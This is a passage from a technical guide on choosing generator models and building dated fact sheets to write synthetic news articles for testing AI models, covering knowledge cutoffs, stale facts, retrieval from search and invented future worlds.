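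The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which was never meant to find the last date in the data. RedPajama's data ended in June 2023, and the estimates were January 2023 from month-level tense and June 2019 from perplexity. Both can be right, since verb tense reflects how late the text extends and perplexity reflects which versions of the articles dominate it. A generator trained on such data would have a recent cutoff and still tend towards old facts.

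The tense method works best for open models whose developers give no date. It needs next-word probabilities, which companies often do not provide for closed models. It gives a single year for the whole model, but a tester also needs to know whether the generator has learned about a particular election or product.

### Knowing a change and writing it

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and merged most of its communes. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used official tables to write questions with one answer that is correct now and one that was correct before the reform, and tested 67 models. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it named the right new province for at least half of 80 old addresses when the question mentioned the reorganisation, and at least 20 models did.

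A model could pass and still not apply the reform in its answers. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5, whose stated cutoff is almost a year after the reform, did better but answered only 41 of the 80 questions correctly. These questions named the old province, which may have led models to repeat it.

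The researchers therefore also tried addresses without a province, and varied where they put the date. With reasoning off and "today is" plus the date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68–100% of cases. With reasoning on and "as of" plus the month in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These were single runs on 80 addresses, planned after the main experiment, but they suggest that testers can reduce stale facts by putting the date in the request for the article, next to the facts it applies to, and letting the generator reason before writing. As the earlier experiments with dates showed, this helps only where the new fact is already in the generator's weights.

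Models also know less about the finer details of recent events. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 each named the successor of all 29 provinces that had been merged into one with a different name. When asked which new commune had replaced an old one, in questions that mentioned the reform, they were right 65%, 46% and 40% of the time, respectively. These results cover one reform in one language, so they are weak evidence for a general rule, and models probably know English-language news about prominent people better. But a generator that knows who won an election may well not know who became deputy finance minister.

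### Comparing two models on the same questions

The tester needs to compare two models, and none of these measurements does that directly. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicts between memory and supplied text, sorts news questions by event date. To find out what each model knows, it first asks the model every question without supporting text and records which ones it gets right, rather than inferring its knowledge from the dates. The same method works for choosing a generator.

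1. Collect changes that have a date: appointments, product launches, mergers, results. Start about a year before the earlier of the two stated cutoffs and continue to the day of writing. Label each change by subject, such as heads of government, company executives or AI products, and record both the new answer and the one it replaced.
2. Remove anything that a model could work out from a calendar or from older news. *LLMLagBench* kept only about one candidate in five, so the first list has to be long.
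3. Ask both models the same questions with search switched off. Reach each model through the same service as in the real test, because some services add the current date to the prompt. Phan and Nguyen found that GPT-5.5, which they reached through a reseller, gave the current date every time they checked.
4. Test the generator in the way it will work, for example by having it write a news sentence that needs the name. Give the tested model a choice between the old and the new answer along with other options, so that a refusal does not hide what it can recognise.
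5. Plot the share of right answers for each month and subject, with one curve for each model.

Guessing inflates the tested model's curve. Questions about events after its release show how often it is right without any knowledge. If that share is *g* and the share of right answers in some month is *a*, an estimate of the share it really knows is

known share = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With *g* = 25% and *a* = 40%, the model knows about 20% of the answers.

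The generator is suitable for a subject if its curve stays high for as long as the tested model's curve is above zero. If a model answers half of a month's 30 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about nine percentage points, so a gap of ten points between the curves may be chance. *LLMLagBench* has about 30 questions a month across all subjects, so a tester who wants separate curves for five subjects needs more questions or must combine several months.

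The tested model may also catch the generator's errors when their curves are equal, because the two models may know different things. If each answers 80% of the questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, the generator will be wrong where the tested model is right on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the questions. This share is worth computing directly because it counts the cases in which the tested model could catch the generator from memory. A generator with a slightly earlier cutoff can do better on this measure if it makes fewer errors.

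### How many roles go out of date

A simple calculation shows how much a few months matter. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a set of articles mentions eight roles, such as ministers and company heads, and each changes hands every four years on average. Assume that a change is equally likely in any month and that the roles change independently. With *n* roles, an average of *T* months between changes and a gap of *d* months between the end of the generator's knowledge and the scenario date,

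expected number of stale roles = *n* × (1 − e^(−*d*/*T*))

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−*n* × *d*/*T*)

Here *n* is 8 and *T* is 48.

| Gap | Expected stale roles | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.3 | 28% |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 63% |
| 8 months | 1.2 | 74% |
| 18 months | 2.5 | 95% |

The tested model can recognize only some of these errors from memory. Suppose the generator's knowledge ends in January 2026, the tested model's ends in July 2026, and the articles are dated July 2027. Over the full 18-month gap, about 2.5 roles become stale. The tested model could have learned only of changes in the first six months, which affect about 0.9 roles. The other 1.6 roles got new holders only after its knowledge ended.

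If the tester switches to a generator whose knowledge also runs to July 2026, the articles still contain about 1.8 stale roles, but the number the tested model can detect from memory falls from 0.9 to zero. A later generator therefore removes the most damaging errors first, though most of the stale facts remain.

Relying on stated cutoff dates can understate the risk of stale facts. By those dates, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends two months before that of Claude Opus 5.5, and the same formula gives a 28% chance of at least one error that Opus could recognize from memory. If Astra's effective cutoff for officeholders were six months earlier than its stated one, the gap would be eight months and the chance 74%. The six months are an assumption, because nobody appears to have published a measurement of Astra's effective cutoff.

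A generator that has seen a new name may still write the old one, and such slips can do nearly as much harm as a six-month gap between the two cutoffs. If it slips on one role in ten, eight roles produce 0.8 errors on average, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, even when the cutoffs are equal.

Changes in real roles come in clusters, because an election can replace a whole cabinet in a week. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it lowers the chance of at least one, because the errors are concentrated in fewer sets of articles. Fixed terms matter more, because a change is certain or nearly certain if a president's term ends within the gap. A tester should leave such roles out of the calculation and look up the dates their terms end.

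### The cutoffs of current models

The table gives the dates from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. The last column shows the formula's result for an article written from memory and dated 20 November 2026, again assuming eight roles that each change every four years on average.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Expected stale roles out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 0.8 |
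| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 (reliable knowledge), August 2025 (training data) | 2.1 to 2.5 |

Either of the 5.5 models can write for GPT-6 Astra, and any of the first three can write for Claude Opus 4.5, judging by their stated dates. Where a developer gives two dates, it is safer to use the earlier one for a generator, since it marks the end of the model's reliable knowledge, and the later one for a tested model, since even patchy knowledge may be enough to expose an error.

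Google's Gemini 4 Argon has been tested on one event, a reform of Vietnamese local government. It failed Phan and Nguyen's test, naming the right new province for fewer than half of the 80 addresses even when the question mentioned the reform. The test covered a narrow subject and ran Argon with low reasoning, so the result does not establish a general cutoff, but it does show that the newest or strongest model is not automatically the best informed. A tester who wanted Argon to write about Southeast Asia would have reason to check its knowledge of the region first.

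### Where a later generator does not help

Developers most need a generator with a later cutoff when they test a model before release. At that point, the tested model often has the latest training data of any model they can use, so no such generator is available. The closest substitute is a model with the same cutoff, or the tested model itself. The tested model then doesn't have consistently more recent knowledge than the generator, but it can still notice the generator's mistakes.

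Researchers who study date effects in general have more choice, because they can test an older model. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 could write the news for a test of Claude Opus 4.5. Its knowledge is ten months more recent, using the later of the two dates for Opus 4.5. However, the results would then describe a model that Anthropic has already replaced. A generator this far ahead also adds true news that is missing from the tested model's training data and that the model may treat as false.

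A margin of a few months is desirable in any case, because training data probably cover the last months before a cutoff thinly. People go on writing about an event for years, and data that end eight weeks after an appointment include only the first reports. Phan and Nguyen note that the Vietnamese press reported the reform weeks before it took effect, so if a model's data ended in between, they could mention the reform without the details. The lower grades of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 27B in the period before their final changepoints also suggest thin coverage, but the February 2023 drop that many models share weakens this evidence. No study cited here measured how a current model's knowledge declines over the last few months before its cutoff.

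Paleka and colleagues recommend that forecasting tests leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, in case the model already knows the outcome. A tester choosing a generator needs a buffer for both models, and can create one by assuming that the tested model knows everything up to its release and that the generator knows only what it answered correctly. Few pairs of models will meet this strict standard. Paleka and colleagues also observe that the time between cutoff and release is getting shorter, which leaves less uncertainty about what the tested model may know.

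Even the best-informed generator's training data ends before the day of writing. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) needed claims about events of November 2025 for *LiveFact*, a test of how well models detect false news. The latest OpenAI model they mention, GPT-5.2, had a stated cutoff of August 2025, so it could not have supplied those claims from memory. They collected the headlines and related reports from the web, gave them to OpenAI's o4-mini to write from, and had people correct the results. A tester whose articles are dated after the generator's cutoff also needs current documents, at least for the months since the cutoff that have already passed.

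## Retrieving recent news before the article is written

A tester can get current documents into the prompt in two ways. The generator can search the web while it writes, or the tester can look up the facts first and have the generator write from a fact sheet, a dated list of who holds which post, which products are current and the latest developments in ongoing stories. A fact sheet takes more preparation, but it lets the tester check each fact before it reaches an article. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on synthetic news, so the advice here is based on question-answering experiments and studies of how chatbots answer questions about the news.

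### From a list of names to an article

1. List the roles, products and running stories that the article will touch. One way to find them is to have the generator write a first draft from memory and mark every name, title and "latest" or "upcoming" thing in it. The draft shows which facts the generator would otherwise fill in by itself.
2. Search for each item within a date window. Run one search for the post or product and another for a change, with words such as "resigns", "appointed" or "replaces".
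3. Open the page and record the answer, the source, the source's date and, where there is one, the date on which the fact stops being true.
4. Paste the whole sheet into the prompt, put the article's date next to the request, and switch off the generator's own search.
5. Tell the generator not to use any time-sensitive name that is missing from the sheet. It can write "the finance minister" or "a rival's newest model" instead, and it can still invent private people such as a shop owner or a passer-by.

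The date window should start no earlier than the tested model's effective cutoff and end on the day of writing. A page from after the cutoff may be out of date by the day of writing, but the tested model cannot detect the resulting error from its training data. An older page is riskier because the training data may include later changes. If the cutoff is June 2026, for example, a finance minister named on a page from March may have left in May, and the training data may include the departure.

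### A sample fact sheet

The sheet below is for an invented article about European public broadcasters and technology companies. The article is dated 4 December 2026, the day it is written, and the tested model is Claude Opus 5.5, so the window runs from July to early December. Two of the sources are about the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Vatican News' *La EBU reúne a los líderes de la información europea en Larnaca* previews the EBU's News Assembly in November, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) covers the EBU's demands on AI companies.

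| Item | Entry | Source and date | How long the entry holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's vice-president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Pedro Pina | Vatican News, November 2026 | No end date known |
| Deputy director of the Vatican's media | Alessandro Gisotti | Vatican News, November 2026 | No end date known |
| Head of business development and partnerships at Eurovision News, part of the EBU | Luis Jiménez | Advanced Television, 8 July 2026 | No end date known; look for a newer source |
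| Anthropic's current Opus model | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's model list, November 2026 | Until Anthropic lists a successor |
| EBU News Assembly | Larnaca, Cyprus, 19–20 November 2026 | Vatican News, November 2026 | Past tense from 21 November |
| The EBU's dispute with AI companies | The EBU wants enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news | Advanced Television, 8 July 2026 | Until a newer report |

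The source for the News Assembly is a preview, so it shows only that the EBU had scheduled the meeting. Before the article mentions the meeting in the past tense, the tester should find a report that it took place.

The sheet leaves out the name of Jean Philip De Tender, whom Markowska (2026) identifies as the EBU's deputy director-general in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. That piece appeared on 16 February 2026, before the window opens, and Opus 5.5's training data could include a change between February and June. Until the tester finds a later source, the article can only refer to "an EBU executive".

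The last column is there because models handle an explicit end date much better than a publication date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 50 recommendations and rules that later changed. They showed models the same old document twice, giving a current date before the change the first time and after it the second. With dates alone, the models mostly failed to switch from the old answer to the new one. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

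Most officeholders have no known end date, but a tester can add the predecessor's name and departure date to a row. This gives the generator an explicit boundary between the old answer and the new one.

### Chatbots that can search still give old news

The broadest evidence on search and outdated facts comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the EBU and the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some broadcasters also added their own questions. 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers, judging each by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

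The journalists found significant problems with accuracy, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, in 20% of these answers. The rates for the four chatbots ranged from 18% to 22%. The study describes outdated facts as one of the most common issues but does not count them separately. Asked in late May who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT also called Olaf Scholz the Chancellor of Germany and Jens Stoltenberg the Secretary General of NATO after both had left those posts. When the Portuguese broadcaster asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the result from 2024, although Portugal had voted again a month earlier.

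All of these chatbots could search the web, which was one of the criteria for including them. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off their pages, and began each question by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. But they left the chatbots on default settings, and they don't describe checking that each answer involved a search. ChatGPT and Copilot linked to web pages in their answers about the Pope. Gemini gave no link and advised the user to look for articles about "Pope Francis", so that answer may have come from its training data. The 20% is therefore the rate for chatbots that could search, and the rate for answers based on a search may be different.

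The results may also be out of date, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round appears to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television still cited the October 2025 figures in its report on the EBU's demands. The closest follow-up is a smaller Polish study, presented in January 2026. Markowska reports that the research company Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa put 60 queries each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and found serious accuracy problems in 19% of the answers, with rates of 8% for Perplexity, 17% for Gemini and 32% for ChatGPT.

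### Facts that nobody looked up

A search usually covers the subject of the article but not the background facts. For an article about a dock strike, the generator may retrieve several good reports on the strike and then add a quotation from the transport minister, whom none of the reports mention. The minister's name then comes from the generator's training data. The errors about Scholz and Stoltenberg look like errors of this kind, although the EBU's report does not give the questions that led to them.

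*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts that change over time, such as who led a country or which team an athlete played for. When the question stated the period, the average share of exactly correct answers was about 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for other organisations. A tester with little time still has reason to look up heads of state first. An outdated president is a rarer error than an outdated fact about a minor organisation, but a more dangerous one, because the tested model probably knows little about minor organisations either and is less likely to notice the mistake.

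A model given a sheet of new facts also often fails to work out their consequences. Zheng and colleagues gave models 542 of their invented future facts and asked 1,314 questions. The two best methods without training placed facts in the prompt. Their accuracy reached 90.86% on questions that asked directly for one fact, but only 32.65% on questions about the consequences of an event, and the models declined to answer 44.13% of the questions about consequences. If a row lists only a country's new prime minister, the generator may use the new name but keep the old cabinet. The tester should write out such consequences, for example by adding a second row to record that the finance and foreign ministers have also changed.

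In the same experiments, accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose, and the baseline methods lost about another 10% on average between 542 and 1,536 facts. A sheet for a set of news articles might have 30 rows, so length should rarely matter, but there is little reason to paste in a whole database.

The rule against names from outside the sheet is meant to catch whatever the list has missed. No published experiment appears to show how reliably models follow such a rule when they write news. ChatEurope (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a chatbot that answers questions about the European Union from a database of its media partners' articles. The team reports that getting the model to rely on the articles instead of its general knowledge was harder than connecting the database. Their first model, the fastest available, also left out details from the articles, and a slower, more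 capable one did clearly better. This is the team's own account and gives no error rates, but it is a reason not to save money on the model that writes the articles.

### Old pages in the search results

A search engine ranks pages mainly by how well they match the query, and an old page can match perfectly. In the EBU's study, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked what NATO does, Copilot cited a video from 2022 and an article from 2014. Both sources were genuine and had presumably been accurate when they appeared.

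Giving a model old articles can make its forecasts worse than giving it none. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduced Daily Oracle, a test in which language models turn each day's news into forecasting questions. Its 31,510 questions cover 2020 to 2024 and include, for example, what the starting price of a new Google phone would be. In one version, the model also received the five best-matching articles from before a chosen date. They were selected with BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by the query words it contains, regardless of its date. When the chosen date was earlier than the model's knowledge cutoff, Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with the articles than without them. With articles from after its cutoff, it improved considerably.

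Sorting by date helps somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues gave models sets of one current and two outdated documents, reordered by a formula that combined relevance with recency. The share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move an outdated document to the top. Testers should therefore take the date from the article itself, since the date in a search result may only be the day the page was last changed.

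The ChatEurope team found that its chatbot did best when a question named a topic, a place and a period. When questions were more general, it was more likely to use articles from the wrong period. A search for "Finance minister Portugal November 2026" is therefore safer than one for "Portuguese finance minister".

If a model compiles the fact sheet, somebody still has to open every link, because a model's summary of a page cannot replace the page. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes an experiment by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, who asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important news events in Quebec. He told them they could search the web and had to give the exact address of each source. Of the 839 addresses he received, 311 led to an article, and the chatbot's summary matched the article in only 142 of those cases.

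### When the sheet and the generator's memory disagree

Even when the prompt contains a good page, the generator can take its answer from the page or from its weights, and either choice can be wrong.

An outdated document can make a model answer a question wrongly even when it knows the correct fact. Ahmed and colleagues measured this with 317 facts in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms that had changed at a known time. They asked each model questions without any document, kept those it answered correctly, and asked them again with one outdated document added. With a neutral heading and no instruction to trust the document, the answer became wrong in 37% of cases for a Qwen model and 30% for a Llama model, though these rates come from only 51 and 53 questions. Even GPT-5.5, a strong model, failed on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without the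 outdated document.

Telling the models to trust the document made the problem much worse, raising the two rates to 75% and 66%. The instruction included the words "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", which is close to what a tester would write above a fact sheet. When the document was current, however, models followed it in 97–100% of trials. So a strict instruction makes the generator use correct rows almost always, but also outdated rows very often.

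How accurate the sheet has to be can be estimated roughly. Let *q* be the share of outdated rows and *f* the share of correct rows that the generator ignores. Suppose, to be cautious, that it copies every outdated row and gets the name wrong whenever it ignores a correct one. Then

share of wrong names = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

With *q* = 5% and *f* = 3%, about 7.9% of the names are wrong. In the earlier calculation, GPT-6 Astra got about 1.1 of eight roles (14%) wrong from memory in an article from November 2026. On these assumptions, the sheet is more accurate than memory if fewer than about 11% of its rows are out of date. *f* comes from questions with short answers and may be higher in a long article.

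The opposite failure, in which a model repeats an old memory despite having a correct document, seems to be less common when the document answers the question directly, but it does happen. Copilot called Francis the current Pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. Gemini, answering Radio France in May 2025, treated Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

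Daily Oracle gives weaker evidence of the same thing. Without articles, the models' average accuracy fell over the five years from 64.68% to 50.74% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions. More recent articles raised accuracy, but it still declined over time. Supplying the article each question came from brought accuracy to around 90%, but most models still declined. Dai and colleagues think the models' knowledge of the world had become too outdated for them to read recent news well. Other causes are possible, because the later questions may have been harder, and in late 2024 the researchers changed the models that wrote the questions. The test also used models that are now several generations old.

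*EvolveBench* tested the effect of text from the wrong period more directly. Zhu and colleagues asked models who held a post on 31 December 2024, the study's present date, and added a paragraph about a former holder. Averaged over five models, the share of correct answers fell by 18.17%. They also asked about the past and added more recent text, such as a paragraph about Trump's election in 2024 alongside a question about who was US president in July 2007. In that test, the share fell by 47.66%.

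This second result suggests a risk in background paragraphs. News articles often describe earlier events, and a generator given a sheet of current names may put today's minister into a meeting that took place three years ago. For these articles, the sheet also needs the date each person took office, and sometimes the predecessor's name. Dates in the text gave the models some protection. When Zhu and colleagues removed them from the misleading paragraphs, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered from the paragraph rose from 14.6% to 39.6%.

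A model can also use neither source and decline to answer. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with four methods in which the model retrieves facts step by step from a network of linked facts. It declined to answer 72.53% of the time and answered only 17.09% of questions correctly on average. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons: the model abstained even when it had the relevant facts, and the methods often failed to find those facts. They don't report how much each contributed. With simpler methods that put facts straight into the prompt, the same model answered 63.32% of questions correctly.

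The low figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a fact sheet would achieve, and the gap between the two figures is a reason to paste in the whole sheet rather than have the generator look up rows. Abstaining is also less of a problem in a news article than in a quiz. A generator that is unsure of a name can avoid an error by writing "the prime minister", as long as it does not also mention the limits of its knowledge.

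### Fact sheet or free search

No published comparison of the work involved turned up, but by a rough count the sheet takes less work for large sets of articles. Thirty rows at five minutes each take two and a half hours, and every article with the same scenario date can use them. If 500 articles each mention eight roles and the generator searches separately for each article, someone would have to check 4,000 names to reach the same certainty. For three or four articles on unrelated subjects, free search followed by a careful reading may be quicker.

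A shared sheet also keeps the articles consistent. With free search, one article may use a page from August and the next a page from November, and the two may name different people for the same post. A tested model that reads both articles can notice the contradiction even if it doesn't know which name is right.

Free search covers more than a sheet, which contains only what the tester thought of. A search can turn up a merger or a scandal that nobody had listed. If the sheet has only three running stories, a hundred articles will keep returning to them, and their world will look as static as one written from memory. The ChatEurope team ran into a related limit when its chatbot received nearly 89,700 messages on a wide range of subjects in 16 months. The team concluded that the chatbot needed a large, constantly updated collection of articles to answer them.

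The risk of copying is higher with free search, because whole articles enter the prompt and the generator can copy their sentences. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in synthetic news, but studies of chatbots give examples. An evaluator at the American broadcaster NPR criticised Perplexity for not marking direct quotations, which the evaluator said could count as plagiarism. Some of the summaries in Roy's experiment were also plagiarised. A model can also change the words of a quotation but keep the speaker's name. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations in the EBU's study, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, some of which were invented. In a synthetic article, such a quotation would attribute to a real person something they never said. A fact sheet with names, dates and one-line summaries in the tester's own words leaves the generator little to copy.

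The two approaches can be combined. A model searches freely for recent developments, a person opens the pages it finds and adds the confirmed developments to the sheet, and the generator then writes with its search switched off.

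## Writing articles dated later than today

A fact sheet can only cover events up to the day it is written. If a tester prepares articles in December 2026 and dates them March 2029, neither a model's training data nor a search can supply the events of the 27 months in between, so the tester has to decide what changed.

Keeping the old holder in every role is also a decision, and it makes the article implausible. If eight roles each change hands every four years on average, as in the earlier example, about 3.4 of them would have new holders after 27 months, and the chance that all eight stayed the same is about 1%. The tested model cannot show that any one of the old names is wrong, but it may detect that none of them has changed in more than two years.

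A tester can fill the gap in four ways: keep today's facts and apply only the changes already scheduled, invent new holders for real offices, use only fictional people and organisations, or forecast changes from a database of facts. Three published datasets show how these choices work in practice. Their makers wanted text that no model could have seen in training, so that they could test how models read documents, learn new facts or extract information. None of them set out to test whether a model behaves differently at a later date, so their evidence for that use is indirect.

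### Changes already on the calendar

The dates of elections, terms of office and sporting events are public years in advance, and software companies often announce when they will retire a product. For American news in March 2029, the most important dates are the presidential election on 7 November 2028 and the end of Donald Trump's term on 20 January 2029.

A tester should apply these scheduled changes whatever else the articles contain, because they are easy to find and the tested model can work them out from the date alone. The schedule may turn out to be wrong, as it did when the pandemic delayed the Tokyo Olympics, but an article that follows it will still be consistent with the training data of a model trained before the postponement.

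However, the calendar rarely shows who will hold a post. The US Constitution's two-term limit rules out Trump as president in March 2029 but doesn't indicate who will succeed him. Much of the news is also about resignations, mergers, scandals and new companies, which aren't on the calendar.

### Invented successors for real offices

A tester can invent the missing names while keeping the office, the country and the institutions real. The setting then mostly matches what the tested model learned in training, but includes signs that time has passed.

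Zheng and colleagues combined scheduled facts with invented ones in their dataset, ParallelEvents. It consists of 41 event graphs, or networks of linked facts about an event, set in the years 2030 to 2035. They include the 2034 football World Cup, a British general election with a close and a landslide version, an economic crisis, a film, four new cities and many natural disasters. For each type of event, the researchers took a real example from Wikidata and had a language model write a fictional one with the same structure. The paper's title differs between versions, so the dataset's name is a more reliable search term.

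The mix of real and fictional names varies by event. Half of the World Cup players are real and currently playing, and the other half are fictional. In the British election, all the party leaders are fictional, but some of the parties exist today.

Much of the effort went into checking the generated events. Two annotators, one of them an author, looked for unrealistic events, repeated names, impossible ages of real players, events in the wrong order and tournament brackets that did not work. They also compared facts across events, so that no two disasters struck the same place at the same time. They discarded and regenerated 26.67% of the events and edited about 35% of the entities in the accepted events by hand. Duplicate coaches were a typical error. The model could not produce consistent election results, so people guided the vote counts. Building the dataset took about 350 hours, or eight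 to nine hours per event graph.

A tester with a few dozen articles needs far less than this. The World Cup graph alone has more than 40,000 facts, including players' spouses, but Zheng and colleagues found that only 20 to 50 facts per event had important consequences. The dataset has no company mergers or product launches, which the researchers leave to future work, so a tester who wants technology news would have to build that part.

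The more prominent the office, the harder it is to invent someone to hold it. A new deputy minister may well be absent from the tested model's training data, but a new US president almost certainly had a public career by 2026, so a completely unfamiliar name could reveal that the article is fake. Using a real politician avoids that problem but attributes invented acts to a living person, and the tested model may rate the choice as unlikely. It is often safest to write "the president" without a name, though a long political article that never gives the name would look odd. Nobody appears to have tested which of these options models rate as most believable.

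### Wholly fictional people and organisations

Making every person, company and place in an article fictional prevents the article from naming a real one that has since been replaced. Glockner and colleagues built their NeoQA dataset this way. It has 15 separate timelines of ten events each and 1,800 news articles, all written by GPT-4o.

Each timeline started from a one-sentence summary, such as a coastal city planning its first seafood festival. GPT-4o then repeated the following steps for each event:

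1. It wrote an outline of ten sentences, added details to each, and corrected contradictions with earlier events.
2. It listed the new names in the outline. Software looked each one up in Wikipedia, and when there was a match, GPT-4o proposed other names until a search found nothing.
3. It wrote an entry for each new person or organisation and updated the existing entries with what had happened to them.
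4. It proposed several directions for the story, and the software picked one at random. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of that next event, only one of which could happen, and the software again picked at random.

Even with new names, a model that always writes the most likely continuation may retell a real event from its training data. The random choice makes this harder by forcing the model to write a less likely continuation. A tester can do the same with real settings, for example by asking the generator for three incompatible outcomes of a court case and picking one at random.

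GPT-4o wrote the articles in the style of four newspapers, from "objective" to "sensational". Each article was meant to cover only selected sentences of the outline. A second model judged that the articles contained the selected information in 98.1% of cases and left out the unselected information in 92.2%. In a separate check of 350 questions with their articles, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the dataset's answer 94% of the time.

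None of these checks measured whether the articles looked like real news. Glockner and colleagues explain that people cannot objectively compare reports about fictional entities with real reports. They also warn that some real names and contradictions may remain.

The fictional names could make a model suspicious. One recurring figure is Selvia Renek, a food blogger of "Varentian" nationality who studied at the University of Alveris and posts on SnapGram. A model may accept an unknown blogger, since most bloggers are missing from its training data. But its training data covers nearly all countries, so it would probably recognise an unknown one as an invention. The Wikipedia check makes this worse for prominent things, because it removes the names that a model would recognise. One user reported that Gemini was suspicious of two news sources in February 2026, which suggests that the risk is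 real.

Fictional names also do not make a story unpredictable. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of four-option questions that link two facts, without seeing any of the articles. Random guessing would have given 25%. The researchers found no obvious clues in the questions they inspected. They suspect that one model's text follows patterns that another model can easily predict. They did not test whether a model can also use such patterns to recognise an invented article.

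Fictional names work well for shop owners, local campaigners, small companies and start-ups founded after the tested model's cutoff. Countries, major newspapers and large companies should keep their real names.

### Changes forecast from a database

The fourth choice is to use statistics to invent the facts. Amalvy and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Known Facts*, forecast 4,209 facts for 2026 from YAGO 4.5, a cleaned-up part of Wikidata that covers events up to 2023. They used about 1.6 million dated facts, such as a player joining a club or a person starting to lead an organisation.

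Their forecasting program, TLogic, searches these facts for rules about what tends to follow what. A rule might be that a player who leaves a club's youth team later joins its first team. The program gives each rule a confidence:

confidence = (times the condition occurred and the conclusion held) / (times the condition occurred)

If, say, 200 players left youth teams and 60 of them joined the first team, the confidence would be 0.3. For each day of 2026, Amalvy and Huang drew a type of change at random, weighted by how often it had occurred in 2022, and four people or things it could apply to. TLogic generated possible completions for each fact, and the program kept the valid one with the highest confidence. It added the new fact to the database before forecasting the next one.

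Filters removed impossible facts, such as a city having a doctoral adviser or a person leaving a club they had never joined. The researchers required the forecasts only to be plausible, not to come true. In tests on known facts that had been held back, TLogic's ten best suggestions included the right answer 43% of the time.

This method is fast and does not depend on a tester's ideas. The forecasts took about 12 hours on eight processor cores, and turning them into short news texts with Llama-3.3-70B cost less than ten dollars. But the program starts from the world of 2023, so it can have a player leave a club in 2026 when he had already left it in 2024. It also only recombines people and organisations from the database, so it cannot introduce a new company or politician.

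Amalvy and Huang checked 80 of the texts by hand. They found no faults in the 30 texts with a single fact, but only 41 of the 50 texts with several facts were fully consistent. One of their published samples is dated Friday, 2 January 2026, but reports in the past tense on four footballers' moves between 6 and 10 January. They had added a publication date to a quarter of the texts to make the facts harder to extract, evidently without requiring it to fall after the events. Any tested model can catch such an error by comparing the dates, whatever its cutoff. They had replaced a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, because it often confused past and future tense in early trials.

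Of the three projects, this one came closest to measuring an effect of the date. The researchers changed only the years in their texts and had Mistral-7B, a small model, extract the facts again. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of facts a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Changing the year from 2022 to 2026 in short texts lowered the score from 67.87 to 65.85, and changing it from 2026 to 2022 in other short texts raised the score from 61.88 to 64.72. They found no significant difference on longer texts. The test measured how well one model extracts facts, so it doesn't show whether the model treated the date as real.

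### A record of the invented world

For most tests, a mixture of the first three choices seems best: real institutions, scheduled changes, invented holders of minor posts, and fictional private people and young companies. The tester then needs to record the invented world by extending the fact sheet beyond the day of writing and marking each entry as fixed, scheduled or invented. Fixed entries are past events, scheduled entries follow from a public calendar or rule, and invented entries are the tester's own decisions.

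Suppose a tester writes several articles for Claude Opus 5.5 on 4 December 2026 and dates them between 12 and 20 March 2029. The record below is for these articles.

| Entry | Mark | Date | Treatment in the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Opus 5.5 | Fixed | September 2026 | An old model |
| US presidential election | Scheduled | 7 November 2028 | Past tense |
| End of Donald Trump's term | Scheduled | 20 January 2029 | "Former president" |
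| Start of the new president's term | Scheduled | 20 January 2029 | "The president", without a name or party |
| Los Angeles Olympics | Scheduled | July 2028 | Past tense, no results |
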